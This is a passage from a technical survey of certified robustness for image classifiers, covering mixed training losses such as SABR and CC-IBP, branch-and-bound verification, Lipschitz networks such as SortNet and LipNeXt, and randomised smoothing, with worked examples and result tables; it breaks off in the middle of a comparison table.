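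IBP-R, which Alessandro De Palma and others proposed in 2022, keeps the attack on the image but runs it over a larger perturbation set than the one used for testing. For CIFAR-10 with a test radius of 2/255, the attack radius is 4.2/255. IBP-R also adds a penalty to the loss that reduces the area of the triangles around unstable ReLUs, which shrinks the relaxation the verifier later uses. The triangle around $h_2$ in the example has an area of 0.015 and vanishes if training makes the unit always on or always off.

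De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* that both methods do well at small radii but fall behind at larger ones.

TAPS (2023) splits the network in two. It propagates a box through the first layers, then runs PGD inside the resulting box to find the worst outcome for the remaining layers. Mao and colleagues explain in their benchmark that the box overestimates the worst case and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for each rival class, which takes more computation but matches what a verifier has to prove. In the two-unit network, splitting after the hidden layer gives the same result as IBP. Only the subtraction $h_1 - h_2$ remains, so the attack finds the worst corner of the box exactly and returns −0.1. The errors can cancel only if the second part is complicated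 enough that the attack misses the worst case.

### SABR: a small box around an attacked point

SABR stands for "small adversarial bounding regions". For each training image, it works as follows:

1. Run PGD over the whole perturbation set to find a damaging input $x_{\text{adv}}$.
2. Choose a smaller radius λε, where λ is between 0 and 1.
3. Move $x_{\text{adv}}$ inwards just far enough for a box of radius λε around it to fit inside the perturbation set.
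4. Propagate this small box with IBP and compute the cross-entropy on the resulting margin bounds.

With λ = 0, the box is a single point and SABR is adversarial training. With λ = 1, it is ordinary IBP training.

In the example, the gradient of the margin at (0.6, 0.2) is zero for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$, so the attack changes only $x_2$. It reaches (0.6, 0.3), where the margin is 0.1. With λ = 0.2, the small box has a radius of 0.02. Its centre must lie within 0.08 of the original input, so it moves back from (0.6, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.28). Inside this box, $h_1$ runs from 0.28 to 0.36 and $h_2$ from 0.14 to 0.22. The margin bound is 0.28 − 0.22 = 0.06, compared with −0.1 for the full box.

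Müller and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and λ = 0.7 at 8/255. With λ = 0.1, the small box is a tenth as wide as the perturbation set in each of 3,072 dimensions, so it occupies $10^{-3072}$ of the set's volume. At 2/255 they weakened the bounds' influence further by multiplying the output intervals of unstable ReLUs by 0.8.

### CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and the parameter α

De Palma and colleagues proposed simpler mixtures. They compute one attacked point and one set of IBP bounds over the full perturbation set, then combine the two with a weight α between 0 and 1. CC-IBP (for "convex combination") mixes the margins before computing the loss:

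$$m_i^{\text{CC}} = (1-\alpha)\,m_i(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\underline{m}_i$$

MTL-IBP (for "multi-task learning") mixes the losses themselves:

$$L^{\text{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

A third version, Exp-IBP, mixes the logarithms of the losses, which gives $L_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\, L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$.

| Loss in the two-unit example | Margin used | Loss |
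|---|---|---|
| Attack alone | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| SABR, λ = 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.664 |
| CC-IBP, α = 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.5 | none, mixes losses | 0.694 |
| Full IBP | −0.1 | 0.744 |

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if a single parameter α moves it all the way from adversarial training to training on the bound. The definition has three conditions:

- At α = 0 the loss equals the loss at the attacked point, and at α = 1 it equals the loss computed from the bounds.
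- For every α in between, its value lies between these two.
- It changes continuously with α and never falls as α rises.

All three mixtures meet these conditions, and so does SABR with λ in the role of α. Raising α makes the network easier to verify but less accurate. The best setting depends on the perturbation radius and on how strong the verifier is.

The same α can give very different loss values in CC-IBP and MTL-IBP. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 10 under attack but an IBP bound of −10, and α is 0.1. CC-IBP combines these into a margin of 8, which gives a loss of about 0.0003, so training does little to tighten the bound. MTL-IBP adds a tenth of the IBP loss, and since the IBP loss is about 10, the total is about 1. When the underlying loss is convex, as cross-entropy is, the MTL-IBP loss is never lower than the CC-IBP loss at the same α, so MTL-IBP usually needs a smaller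 α.

On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues set α to 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.004 for MTL-IBP at 2/255, and to 0.5 for both at 8/255. At 2/255 they also used IBP-R's larger attack radius of 4.2/255. The attacked point can then lie outside the set that the bounds cover, so the ordering in the definition is no longer guaranteed.

### Whether the loss needs to match the worst case

Müller and colleagues argue that SABR works because it estimates the worst-case loss well. They tested this on small MNIST networks by using mixed-integer programming to compute the exact worst-case margin for 100 test images. Although SABR's estimates often missed the true worst case, they were generally closer to it than those of IBP or a strong PGD attack.

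De Palma and colleagues doubt that a training loss works best when it is closest to the worst-case loss. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several values of α and compared each training loss with a much tighter bound, which a verifier computed in 15 seconds per rival class. They judged the networks by the sum of the ordinary loss and this tighter bound. The best networks were often not the ones whose training loss was closest to the bound. Their training losses were above it at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

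For CC-IBP at 2/255, the closest match was at α = 0.003, which gave 81.93% standard accuracy and 61.12% certified accuracy. The better setting by De Palma and colleagues' criterion, α = 0.01, gave 79.95% and 63.70%. This mostly trades standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so the experiment is weak evidence that a close match does harm and better evidence that it is unnecessary. SABR also worked well at 2/255 when they trained it at a radius of 4.2/255. Its small box can then lie entirely outside the test perturbation set, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the box works by containing the worst input.

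### An unsound loss and a sound guarantee

Müller and colleagues state that SABR's loss is not a sound bound. Xu and Singh (2025) repeat the point in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, although they build on SABR to train networks that stay certifiable after compression.

The SABR and CC-IBP training losses are not certificates, as the earlier one-input network on which PGD failed shows. Its margin, $0.2 - 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.55)$, is negative near the edge of the perturbation set at 0.6, but an attack that starts at the original input, 0.5, never moves. A SABR box of radius 0.02 around 0.5 gives a margin of 0.2. CC-IBP with α = 0.5 averages the margin at the attack's point, 0.2, with the IBP bound of −0.05 and gets 0.075. Both values are positive even though the network is not robust.

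The guarantee comes from the verifier, whose proof holds regardless of how the network was trained. For the one-input network, a sound verifier could not return a positive lower bound, and evaluating the network at 0.6 would reveal the error.

Both a training loss that uses no attack and a guarantee that relies on none are attack-agnostic, but either can occur without the other:

| Training and test | Loss uses an attack | Robustness claim rests on an attack |
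|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, tested with AutoAttack | yes | yes |
| IBP training, tested with AutoAttack alone | no | yes |
| IBP training, then a sound verifier | no | no |
| SABR, CC-IBP or MTL-IBP, then a sound verifier | yes | no |

Verifiers rarely finish on adversarially trained networks, although they can certify them in principle. Müller and colleagues measured the share of ReLUs that box bounds leave unstable over the perturbation set, using CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. It was 65.5% after PGD training, 3.67% after SABR and 1.18% after IBP. A verifier may have to split each unstable ReLU into two cases, so mixed losses such as SABR keep its work manageable without forcing the boxes to be tight.

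### Branch and bound

The verifiers used with these methods rely on branch and bound. For one image and one rival class, the procedure is:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If it is positive, the margin is proved positive.
2. Otherwise, search for an input with a negative margin. If the search finds one, the specification is false.
3. If neither step settles the question, pick an unstable ReLU and split the problem into the case where it is on and the case where it is off.
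4. Bound each case separately. Discard any case with a positive bound and split the others again.
5. Stop when no cases remain, when a bad input turns up or when time runs out.

Every input in the perturbation set belongs to at least one case, so the lowest of the cases' bounds holds for the whole set. Step 2 usually involves an attack, which can only disprove robustness. If the attack fails, the verifier still has to prove every remaining case.

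In the two-unit network, $h_1$ is always on, so $h_2$ is the only unit to split:

- If $h_2$ is off, the margin is $x_1 - x_2$, which is at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.
- If $h_2$ is on, the margin is $(x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2 - 0.7) = 0.7 - 2x_2$, which is at least 0.1.

The lower of the two is 0.1, which is the exact minimum because the network reaches it at (0.6, 0.3). Splitting works here because the network is linear in each case, so $x_1$ cancels completely. Splitting would not help IBP alone, because the interval for $h_2$ still runs from 0 to 0.3 when $h_2$ is on, and IBP again gives −0.1. Branch and bound therefore uses linear relaxations such as CROWN inside each case.

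At ε = 0.1 the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.05, so a verifier used only to prove robustness would stop before splitting. At ε = 0.13 it gives −0.04, which is inconclusive. Splitting on $h_2$ then gives lower bounds of 0.14 with $h_2$ off and 0.04 with it on. Both are positive, which proves robustness.

De Palma and colleagues first try IBP and CROWN, which are fast. If these fail, they run branch and bound for up to 1,800 seconds per image, though the program may stop sooner if it estimates that it will run out of time. It chooses the next ReLU to split using a score based partly on the area of the unit's triangle, since a large triangle suggests a loose bound. Mao and colleagues allow 1,000 seconds per image. Most images need far less than these limits. Müller and colleagues report about 28 hours for CIFAR-10 on one graphics card, or about ten seconds for each of the 10,000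 test images.

An image counts as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time on it. The network may still be robust at that image, so a longer time limit or a better verifier can raise certified accuracy without any change to the network. A short limit can understate a network's robustness, but it cannot produce a false certificate.

The choice of verifier matters most for networks trained with a small α. De Palma and colleagues verified the same CC-IBP networks in three ways, with these certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

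| Radius | IBP | Better of IBP and CROWN | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.00% | 52.37% | 63.78% |
| 8/255 | 34.02% | 34.02% | 35.27% |

At 2/255, IBP certifies no images, even though its bounds were part of the training loss. Müller and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the size of SABR's box. With the full box, all their verifiers gave similar results. As the box shrank, certified accuracy under IBP fell quickly. Under branch and bound, it first rose because the networks became more accurate, then fell once they became too hard to verify.

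### How strong the training attack must be

Experiments on SABR and CC-IBP varied the attack and kept the rest of each method largely fixed. The SABR results cover the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the CC-IBP results cover all 10,000. When De Palma and colleagues removed the attack from CC-IBP, they raised α to make the networks easier to verify.

| Loss and radius | Attack during training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
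|---|---|---|---|
| SABR, 2/255 | none, box around the original image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| SABR, 2/255 | none, box placed at random | 84.1% | 28.3% |
| SABR, 2/255 | one step | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| SABR, 2/255 | eight-step PGD | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| CC-IBP, 2/255 | none | 82.12% | 38.80% |
| CC-IBP, 2/255 | one step | 80.22% | 62.94% |
| CC-IBP, 2/255 | eight-step PGD | 80.09% | 63.78% |
| CC-IBP, 8/255 | none | 57.95% | 33.21% |
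| CC-IBP, 8/255 | one step | 53.71% | 35.27% |
| CC-IBP, 8/255 | eight-step PGD | 53.12% | 35.17% |

At 2/255, the attack is essential, but a single step provides most of the benefit. At 8/255, removing the attack lowers certified accuracy by only two percentage points, probably because the bound has much more weight there. The difference between one step and eight at this radius is too small to be meaningful, since four runs of the one-step version ranged from 34.73% to 35.34%.

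The one-step attack adds little training time. At 2/255, training with CC-IBP took about 2.6 hours without an attack, 3.0 hours with a one-step attack and 4.9 hours with an eight-step attack.

Single-step adversarial training is prone to catastrophic overfitting. De Palma and colleagues checked for it by comparing a step of 1.25ε, which earlier work had used to prevent it, with a step of 10ε, which pushes the attacked image to the edge of the perturbation set. With CC-IBP at 8/255, certified accuracy was 34.77% for the shorter step and 35.27% for the longer one. A network with catastrophic overfitting could not have reached either figure. They suspect that the IBP term prevents the problem, but they did not test this directly.

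In the one-input network, the IBP term could help when the attack stays at 0.5. SABR's small box then covers only the flat part of the margin, so no gradient reaches the factor of 5 that causes the error. CC-IBP's bound covers the whole interval from 0.4 to 0.6, so its gradient still reduces that factor, with a strength proportional to α. At the values of α used for small radii, this effect can be weak, and the method relies more on the attack.

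Mixed losses bring back some dependence on the attack. With these losses, a weak attack lowers the share of images that the verifier can certify, so the experimenter sees the damage. In adversarial training, testing with the same weak attack can hide it. The attack becomes another setting to tune, and Kaulen and colleagues tune the number of PGD steps, the step size and the attack radius together with the weight on the bound.

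## Bounding sensitivity: Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing

The methods so far certify a prediction by enclosing every output the network can produce on the perturbation set. Another approach limits how fast the output can change. If the margin can fall no faster than a known rate, its size at the original input gives a minimum distance an attacker would have to move the input to change the label. Lipschitz networks build this limit into their layers. Randomised smoothing creates it by taking a vote among the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input. Both give a certified radius for each image without relying on an attack.

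Most of this work measures changes by ℓ2 distance, the straight-line distance between two images. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, then

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

The perturbation sets in the earlier sections limited the ℓ∞ distance instead, which is the largest change to any single pixel value.

### From a margin to a radius

A network $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its logits never move more than $L$ times as far as its input:

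$$\|f(x') - f(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

Suppose the image moves by a distance $r$. The logits then move by at most $Lr$. The margin falls fastest when the correct logit drops by $Lr/\sqrt2$ and a rival's rises by the same amount, which together use up the whole distance $Lr$. The margin therefore falls by at most $\sqrt2\,Lr$. If $m$ is the margin against the closest rival, no change smaller than

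$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can alter the label. With $m = 0.5$ and $L = 1$, the radius is about 0.354.

Computing this radius takes one ordinary forward pass if $L$ is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, points out that such a certificate proves that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct. A network that confidently misclassifies an image can have a certified radius around the wrong prediction.

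The usual way to bound $L$ is to multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants. If one layer at most doubles distances and the next at most triples them, the two together increase distances at most sixfold. For ℓ2 distance, the constant of an affine layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1.

In the earlier two-unit network, the layer that computes $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 0.7$ has a Lipschitz constant of √2, and so does the final subtraction $h_1 - h_2$. Their product is 2, so the margin of 0.3 cannot reach zero at any distance less than 0.15. The bound is exact because the margin reaches zero at (0.6, 0.35), which is 0.15 from the input.

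But the product is usually much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one affine layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by ⅓, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 9. The two-unit network avoids this because its first layer stretches all directions equally.

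A large margin is weak evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is also small. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. In an ordinary 56-layer network, the margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network was built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its certified radius at the same image was about 0.24.

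### Layers that preserve distances

Most designers give every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz. They also try to stop layers from shrinking distances, because a network that shrinks them at every layer cannot produce large margins. Orthogonal matrices, which satisfy $W^\top W = I$, meet both goals because they only rotate or reflect vectors and so preserve their lengths.

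An ordinary gradient step destroys this property, and Brau and colleagues sort the remedies by where they impose the constraint:

- In the loss: training adds a penalty on $\|W^\top W - I\|^2$. This pulls the matrix towards orthogonality but does not guarantee that it gets there.
- In the network: training adjusts an unrestricted matrix $\theta$, and the layer uses $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$, which is orthogonal whatever $\theta$ is. For a layer with two units, this is a rotation, and training only changes its angle.
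- In the optimiser: each update multiplies the current orthogonal matrix by another one, so the result is orthogonal too.

The choice of activation function also matters. A ReLU never increases distances, but it often shrinks them, since it maps both −1 and −3 to 0. GroupSort, by Cem Anil and colleagues (2019), sorts the values within small groups instead of discarding the negative ones. Its most common version, MaxMin, outputs the maximum of each pair of values followed by the minimum. Sorting only rearranges values, so it preserves the vector's norm. It also lets a network represent simple functions such as $|x| = \max(x, -x)$, which a plain stack of norm-limited ReLU layers cannot represent without flattening the slope. Brau and colleagues add that ReLUs can do this too in 1-Lipschitz residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to its own input.

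Training must then produce margins large enough to be useful. For a target radius ε, the margin has to exceed $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$. A typical target is 36/255, or about 0.141, which requires a margin of 0.2 if $L = 1$. One loss penalises any shortfall directly:

$$\max\big(0,\; \sqrt2\,L\varepsilon - m\big)$$

Another loss subtracts the required margin from the correct logit before applying the usual cross-entropy, which trains the network to keep the correct logit above the others by at least that margin. A third, called GloRo, adds an extra class whose logit is the highest competing logit plus $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$. If the extra class does not have the highest logit, the prediction is certified at radius ε. None of these losses requires an attack, so both the training and the guarantee are attack-agnostic.

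### SortNet and changes to every pixel

The same reasoning works for ℓ∞ distance, with different constants. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no logit changes by more than $L\varepsilon$, so the margin falls by at most $2L\varepsilon$ and the certified radius is $m/(2L)$. The constant of an affine layer is now the largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit. In the two-unit network, both the first layer and the subtraction have a constant of 2. Their product, 4, gives a radius of 0.3/4 = 0.075, the same as IBP and half the true limit.

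Keeping every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 severely restricts the network here, because the absolute weights into a unit can total at most 1. Suppose a unit should respond if any one of $d$ inputs switches from 0 to 1. At least one input has a weight of $1/d$ or less, so the unit barely reacts when that input switches. The maximum of the inputs is also 1-Lipschitz, but it would rise by 1.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, proved that no activation function that acts on one unit at a time can solve this. For logical OR and many similar rules, they constructed data on which networks with such activations cannot have a certified ℓ∞ radius above $1/(2d)$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, although some other 1-Lipschitz function achieves ½. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, the limit is about 0.0006. MaxMin networks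 can avoid this limit only if they are deep, and earlier researchers had used at most four layers because deeper networks were hard to train.

In one design that works well, each unit computes the ℓ∞ distance between its inputs and a stored list of values, which is the largest absolute difference between them. Zhang and colleagues generalised this into SortNet. Each SortNet unit adds a bias to every input, takes absolute values, sorts the results from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum. The $i$-th largest value has weight $(1-\rho)\rho^{i-1}$, with ρ between 0 and 1. The weights add up to less than 1, so the unit is 1-Lipschitz.

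Sorting thousands of values for every unit would make training slow. A faster method keeps each value with probability $1-\rho$ and takes the largest of those kept. The result equals the weighted sum on average. For the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 with $\rho = 0.5$, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the sum is 0.6. The random method returns 0.9 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time, 0.2 an eighth of the time and otherwise 0, which also averages 0.6.

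On CIFAR-10, one pass through the training data took 13 to 14 seconds. The certified accuracies were:

| Images and ℓ∞ radius | SortNet, certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.14% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.40% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.39% |

At 8/255 this is about five percentage points more than CC-IBP certified with branch and bound, but at 2/255 it is almost seven points less. SortNet's certificates for these networks come directly from the margin, without a verifier. Zhang and colleagues also put a small ordinary network on top of a SortNet and bounded that part with IBP. The combined network certified 9.54% of ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

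### LipNeXt and networks with billions of parameters

Lipschitz networks for ℓ2 distance had long remained small, mostly with 32 million parameters or fewer, and did poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) attributes this to the computation needed to keep layers orthogonal, especially convolutions. BRONet, a leading network from 2025, converts its convolutions to the frequency domain and back, which requires complex numbers and prevents it from using fast low-precision arithmetic. LiResNet, from 2023, repeatedly estimates the Lipschitz constant of each block, and its training sometimes overflowed at low precision.

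LipNeXt has no convolutions. The network stores several numbers, called channels, at each position in the image, and every block processes them as follows:

1. Add a learned number that depends on the position.
2. Rotate the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shift a few of them by one position up, down, left or right, and rotate back.
3. Multiply by a second orthogonal matrix and add a bias.
4. Replace three quarters of the channels with their absolute values.

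The shifts let neighbouring positions exchange information without changing any lengths. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution that acts on one channel and wraps around at the image edges preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign.

The optimiser keeps the matrices orthogonal by multiplying each one by a matrix exponential. Computing the exponential exactly would be slow, but large networks train with small steps, so the first few terms of its power series are usually enough. The small errors from this approximation would build up, so after every pass through the data the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

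The table shows the ImageNet results. "Generated data" means extra training images from a diffusion model. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for the two radii.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Standard / certified, ℓ2 radius 36/255 | Standard / certified, ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0% / 38.3% | not reported |
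| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At a radius of 36/255, the largest LipNeXt certified 3.6 percentage points more images than BRONet trained on the same data, but half a point more than BRONet trained with generated images. LipNeXt also has about 23 times as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from its design. CIFAR-10 provides a fairer test. At the same radius, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certified 71.2% of images there, and a BRONet with 68 million certified 70.6%. The gap was wider at 108/255, where they certified 45.9% and 42.5%.

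LipNeXt has a clearer advantage in speed. On eight graphics cards, its one-billion-parameter model took 8.9 minutes for one pass through ImageNet, while the much smaller BRONet took 10.5 minutes.

Hu and colleagues then varied the size of the network, using 400 of the ImageNet classes and a radius of 1. With 32 blocks, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. The first doubling added 3.3 points and the second added 3.8, and each roughly quadrupled the number of parameters. Adding depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 blocks to 26.9% with 64, then fell to 26.8% with 128. The "modern scaling trends" mentioned in the abstract therefore apply mainly to width.

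Small datasets also limit the gains from larger networks. On CIFAR-10, quadrupling the parameters to 256 million raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting. After they added generated images to the training data, a network with 512 million parameters reached 81.7% at the smaller radius and 55.8% at the larger.

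LipNeXt borrows design ideas from transformers but leaves out their central component, attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Randomised smoothing: a vote under noise

Randomised smoothing places no restrictions on the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the class that $f$ most often assigns to noisy copies of the image:

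$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise η adds an independent, normally distributed amount to each pixel value, with standard deviation σ. If the winning class has a probability of at least $p > \tfrac12$, then $g$ returns the same class for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

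Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The proof asks which base classifier, among all those with a winning probability of $p$ at the original image, loses the most votes after this move. The answer is a linear one whose boundary lies at right angles to δ. Its winning probability falls to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, a move of 0.3 reduces the probability from 90% to about 75% at worst. The class keeps its majority until the expression falls to ½, at the radius above. A real network usually loses fewer votes, but Cohen and colleagues show that nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone, because the network might be the linear classifier.

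Brau and colleagues explain that smoothing is a form of Lipschitz bound. Noise blurs the boundaries between classes, so the winning probability $p$ cannot change suddenly, even if $f$ does. Specifically, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes at a rate of at most $1/\sigma$. More noise therefore allows larger radii, but it also makes the image harder to recognise.

### Sampling and the chance of error

Nobody can compute the winning probability of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

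1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Compute a lower limit on its true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above ½, use it as $p$ and report the radius. Otherwise abstain.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the certified radius drops only from 0.641 to 0.632. Even if all 100,000 agree, the limit stays slightly below 1, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ.

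The method scaled to full-size ImageNet pictures in 2019, when no other certified defence did. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 test images with a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier:

| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

At a radius of 1, smoothing in 2019 certified considerably more images than the largest LipNeXt did in 2026 (22.4%). But LipNeXt certifies with one forward pass, whereas smoothing took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Predicting by smoothing without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies of the image, although the vote was too close to decide the class for 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, this fell to 1%.

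A Lipschitz certificate covers the deterministic network that produces the prediction and, rounding errors aside, cannot be wrong. A smoothing certificate covers $g$, the result of an ideal vote with infinitely many copies, and has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, which allows for an average of up to ten false certificates over 10,000 test images.

A deployed system votes over a finite number of noisy samples, so it can abstain even inside the certified radius. An attacker can exploit this by moving the image until the vote is nearly tied.

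Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% error rate unacceptable for security-critical uses, and warn that reducing it takes many more samples. That warning seems overstated, because in the example with 90,000 votes, reducing the chance of error to one in a million with the same number of samples lowers the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628. The large number of samples needed in the first place is the more serious drawback.

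The difference in computing time is largest for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built Lipschitz networks for street scenes and computed certificates for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds. They report that this was about 600 times faster than smoothing, with comparable certificates. A more elaborate smoothing method took 1,204 seconds per image.

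### Training a classifier to recognise noisy images

The radius formula holds however $f$ was trained, but it gives a useful radius only if $f$ usually classifies noisy copies of the input correctly. Ordinary networks don't, because the noise is far larger than the changes it guards against. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it by an ℓ2 distance of about 194, while the certified radius is at most about 1.9. Cohen and colleagues therefore added noise with the same σ to every training image.

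Hadi Salman and colleagues (2019) attacked the smoothed classifier during training. Their attack averages the base classifier's outputs over several noisy copies of an image and follows the gradient of this average to find an adversarial image. The network then trains on noisy copies of that adversarial image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) credits this method with the best certified ℓ2 radii at the time. As with SABR and CC-IBP, the attack affects only training, and the certificate still comes from the noisy vote. MACER (2020) avoids the attack by training directly for a larger certified radius.

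Another option is to leave the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and others used a diffusion model as the denoiser, since such models generate images by removing normally distributed noise step by step. Every noisy copy passes through the denoiser and then an ordinary classifier, and the two together serve as $f$. The proof makes no assumptions about $f$, so it covers this combination. The disadvantage is that the denoiser has to process every noisy copy.

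Recent research tries to avoid most of the sampling. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the network near the image with a linear approximation and use it to estimate how noise would spread the logits. They then sample from this estimated distribution, which takes very little computation. They report certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, and higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing without training on noise.

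Lin and colleagues argue that their certificates remain valid, but the confidence limit covers only the error from sampling the estimated distribution, not any error in the estimate itself. In the one-input network that defeated PGD, for example, the margin is flat at the original input of 0.5, so a linear approximation there predicts that noise changes nothing. With σ = 0.1, however, the real network would misclassify about 18% of the noisy copies.

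### Why ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii are not comparable

An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 are not directly comparable because they limit different things. The ℓ2 radius limits the combined size of the changes to all the pixel values. Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8. An ℓ∞ radius limits the change to each pixel separately, so an attacker can change every pixel by the full radius.

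Each kind of certificate does imply one of the other kind, but a much weaker one. If all $d$ values change by ε, the image moves by an ℓ2 distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so an ℓ2 radius of $R$ guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only $R/\sqrt d$. In the other direction, an attacker can spend the whole ℓ2 budget on a single value, so an ℓ∞ radius of ε guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only ε. For CIFAR-10, where $d$ is 3,072 and $\sqrt d$ is about 55, this gives:

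| Certificate | ℓ2 radius it guarantees | ℓ∞ radius it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 36/255 | 0.141 | 0.65/255 |
| ℓ2, 1 | 1 | 4.6/255 |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 0.008 | 2/255 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.031 | 8/255 |

A network may be more robust than these conversions show, but proving it requires a certificate for the other distance. Converting is also less useful for larger images. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.66/255, less than one brightness step. Changing the smoothing noise does not remove this obstacle. Zhang and colleagues cite several proofs that randomised smoothing cannot give useful ℓ∞ certificates beyond a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$.

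## Certified and adversarial training compared

Published scores for certified and adversarial training are hard to compare because they usually come from different networks, training data and tests. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues removed most of these differences by training the same seven-layer convolutional network with two adversarial and six certified methods. They tested every version against changes of at most ε to each pixel value. The adversarially trained networks classified ordinary images more accurately and usually withstood attacks better, but the verifier could not certify them on any image it was run on.

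### The same network trained both ways

The two adversarial methods are PGD training and EDAC, a 2023 method that uses extra gradient steps to make robustness carry over better to new images. The table compares them with IBP and whichever certified method had the highest certified accuracy in each setting. Each cell lists standard accuracy, empirical robust accuracy and, for the certified methods, certified accuracy, in that order.

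| Images and radius | PGD | EDAC | IBP | Best certified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 / 98.97 | 99.58 / 98.95 | 98.87 / 98.27 / 98.26 | TAPS: 99.16 / 98.58 / 98.52 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 / 93.83 | 99.51 / 95.02 | 98.54 / 94.30 / 93.80 | TAPS: 98.56 / 94.66 / 93.95 |
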